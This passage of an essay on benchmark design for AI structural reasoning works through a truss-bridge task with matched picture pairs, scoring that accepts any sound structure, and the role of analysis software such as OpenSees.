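These comparisons multiply the number of runs. Written coordinates, like the programs in BenchCAD, can also make the reasoning easier. Some errors fit neither category. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could extract facts about a diagram's boxes and links from inside models that did poorly on questions about the same facts. A cautious report would give the scores with the picture, with exact geometry and without either, and describe the difference as the benefit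 of written geometry.

### Accept any sound structure

If the picture doesn't determine part of the answer, the test shouldn't require that part to match the original design. *StructureClaw* acknowledges that its strict comparison with reference models can count valid engineering alternatives as errors. DreamHouse's pixel-by-pixel comparison of hidden studs has the same problem.

A fairer test of a house with a finished exterior would have two parts. A program would cover the model's frame with the same boards and roofing as the target and compare only the exteriors. A structural solver would then check the frame without comparing it to the target, so two walls with different but permitted stud spacings could both get full marks.

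This step takes the most work because the solver has to judge designs that nobody anticipated. A model can also still pass with the generic safe frame, or at least with one stretched to fit the right exterior. A limit on timber would make wasteful frames fail, and matched pairs or questions about changes would test the model's understanding of why its frame stands up.

### The bridge task rewritten

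A test designer can apply all seven steps to the 60-metre bridge without hiding any of its members. The picture shows the height, the number of panels and the direction in which the diagonals slope. The text gives the span, the load of 50 kN per metre on each truss, a safety factor of 1.5 and the size of every member, but doesn't include the words "Pratt" or "Howe".

In this version, the chords are the 400-millimetre boxes with 14-millimetre walls. The verticals and diagonals are square steel tubes, 300 millimetres wide, with 10-millimetre walls, except for one diagonal in the left half whose walls are only 6 millimetres thick. The model has to name the member that would fail, if there is one, and repair it. A member fails if its stress exceeds the yield strength of 355 MPa, if its walls ripple, or if its compression exceeds the load at which Euler's formula says it bows sideways.

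The thin tube bows at a compression of 1,873 kN. Whether it fails depends on its position and on the slope of the diagonals.

| Position of the thin tube | Force with safety factor | Diagonals in tension (Pratt) | Diagonals in compression (Howe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 2,784 kN | Fails, at 395 MPa | Fails by bowing |
| Panel 2 | 1,989 kN | Holds, at 282 MPa | Fails by bowing |
| Panel 3 | 1,193 kN | Holds, at 169 MPa | Holds |

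When the thin tube is in panel 2, the two bridges have the same text, and only the picture shows which one is unsafe. A blind solver that always gives the same answer to the same text can't get both right. Moving the tube between panels 1 and 2 of the Pratt truss changes the text but not the picture. The designer can also change only the load. At 40 kN per metre, the thin tube in panel 1 of the Pratt truss would hold, with a stress of 316 MPa. All of these bridges have a span-to-depth ratio of 8.

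The simple solvers do badly. Always naming the thin tube is right in three of the six cases, and so is always answering that nothing fails. Neither solver gets both cases right in a pair whose correct answers differ. A measuring script could recover the geometry but would still have to calculate the forces. However, a solver that can't see the picture but is good at statics and assumes every bridge is a Pratt truss gets five of the six cases right. To make the picture necessary, the designer should use many pairs like the one in panel 2.

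A model can also find the repair without any calculation, because giving the thin tube the same 10-millimetre walls as its neighbours always works. The test designer can prevent this by asking for the thinnest wall that works, in whole millimetres. In panel 1, the answer is 7 millimetres for the Pratt truss and 10 millimetres for the Howe truss.

Another version could allow any repair within a weight limit, including new members. The solver would then have to recheck the whole truss.

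Small measuring errors shouldn't decide the result. GRIP's generator rejects scenes that fall close to a dividing line, and a bridge generator can do the same. In the example picture, misreading the height by one pixel changes the force in a diagonal by about 0.5%, while the closest case in the table is 6% from its limit. Running the same items with the height, panel count and slope stated in words would show how much worse the model does when it has to read them from the picture.

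This task may well be easy for the best current models, given their scores on the truss problems by Apostolakis and colleagues, the closest precedent. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests on which most current models struggle, which helps to rank models. But a test of whether models have an ability only has to be hard to pass without that ability, even if every current model passes it. In that case, the test designer could move on to large three-dimensional frames, which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to model correctly.

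### Showing the structure or hiding it

A bridge's appearance and its soundness are much less closely linked than Yang and colleagues suggest, as the identical-looking chords and the thin diagonal show. They stopped using bridges because they thought the link was too close, but the pilot's problem was that no known test depended on differences like those in the chords and the diagonal.

Hiding the frame makes measurement harder, but it also removes information an engineer would need to find the one correct answer. The rewritten bridge task gives the model all the information it needs and makes the calculation the difficult part. A human engineer could do it, and the score would be easy to interpret.

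Unlike the bridge task, DreamHouse tests whether a model can place hundreds of members in a consistent frame. The two approaches would work well together. DreamHouse records what each timber is and how it relates to the others, so a program could cut one joist short in a sound house and produce pictures of the bare frame from inside and outside. The model would then have to find the fault. Each of the 26,543 houses could supply many matched pairs, and the repaired house would have to pass the same structural tests as before.

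### Whether an analysis program should count

An engineer would probably check the rewritten bridge with software. *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025) describes programs such as OpenSees and SAP2000 as common tools for this work and notes that using them well takes knowledge of structural engineering. Forbidding these programs would make the test less like an engineer's work.

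Such programs can also raise a score considerably. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) reports 56.8% for a language model with a single prompt and 98.6% for a system that checks its designs with an analysis program and revises them. The higher figure is good evidence of what the whole system can do, but much weaker evidence of what the language model could work out for itself.

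When a model passes a test using a structural analysis program, whether the pass should count depends on the claim being tested. It should count as evidence that the system can produce safe designs, as long as users will have the same program. Whether it also shows that the model can reason about structure depends on which part of the work the program did. If the model had to identify the supports, loads and connections from the picture and enter them correctly, it did an important part of the reasoning, and the program did the arithmetic.

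Passing should be treated as weak evidence of structural reasoning if the program also reports whether the model's answer is right. A script that does no structural reasoning could thicken the truss's 33 members one at a time and resubmit until the bridge passed. The designer can prevent this by letting the model run its own analyses but not the scorer, and by accepting only one final answer.

The fairest way to run the test is both with and without the analysis program, publishing both scores. When the model has the program, it can also predict a result before running its first analysis, such as which diagonals will go from tension to compression when the lorry moves.
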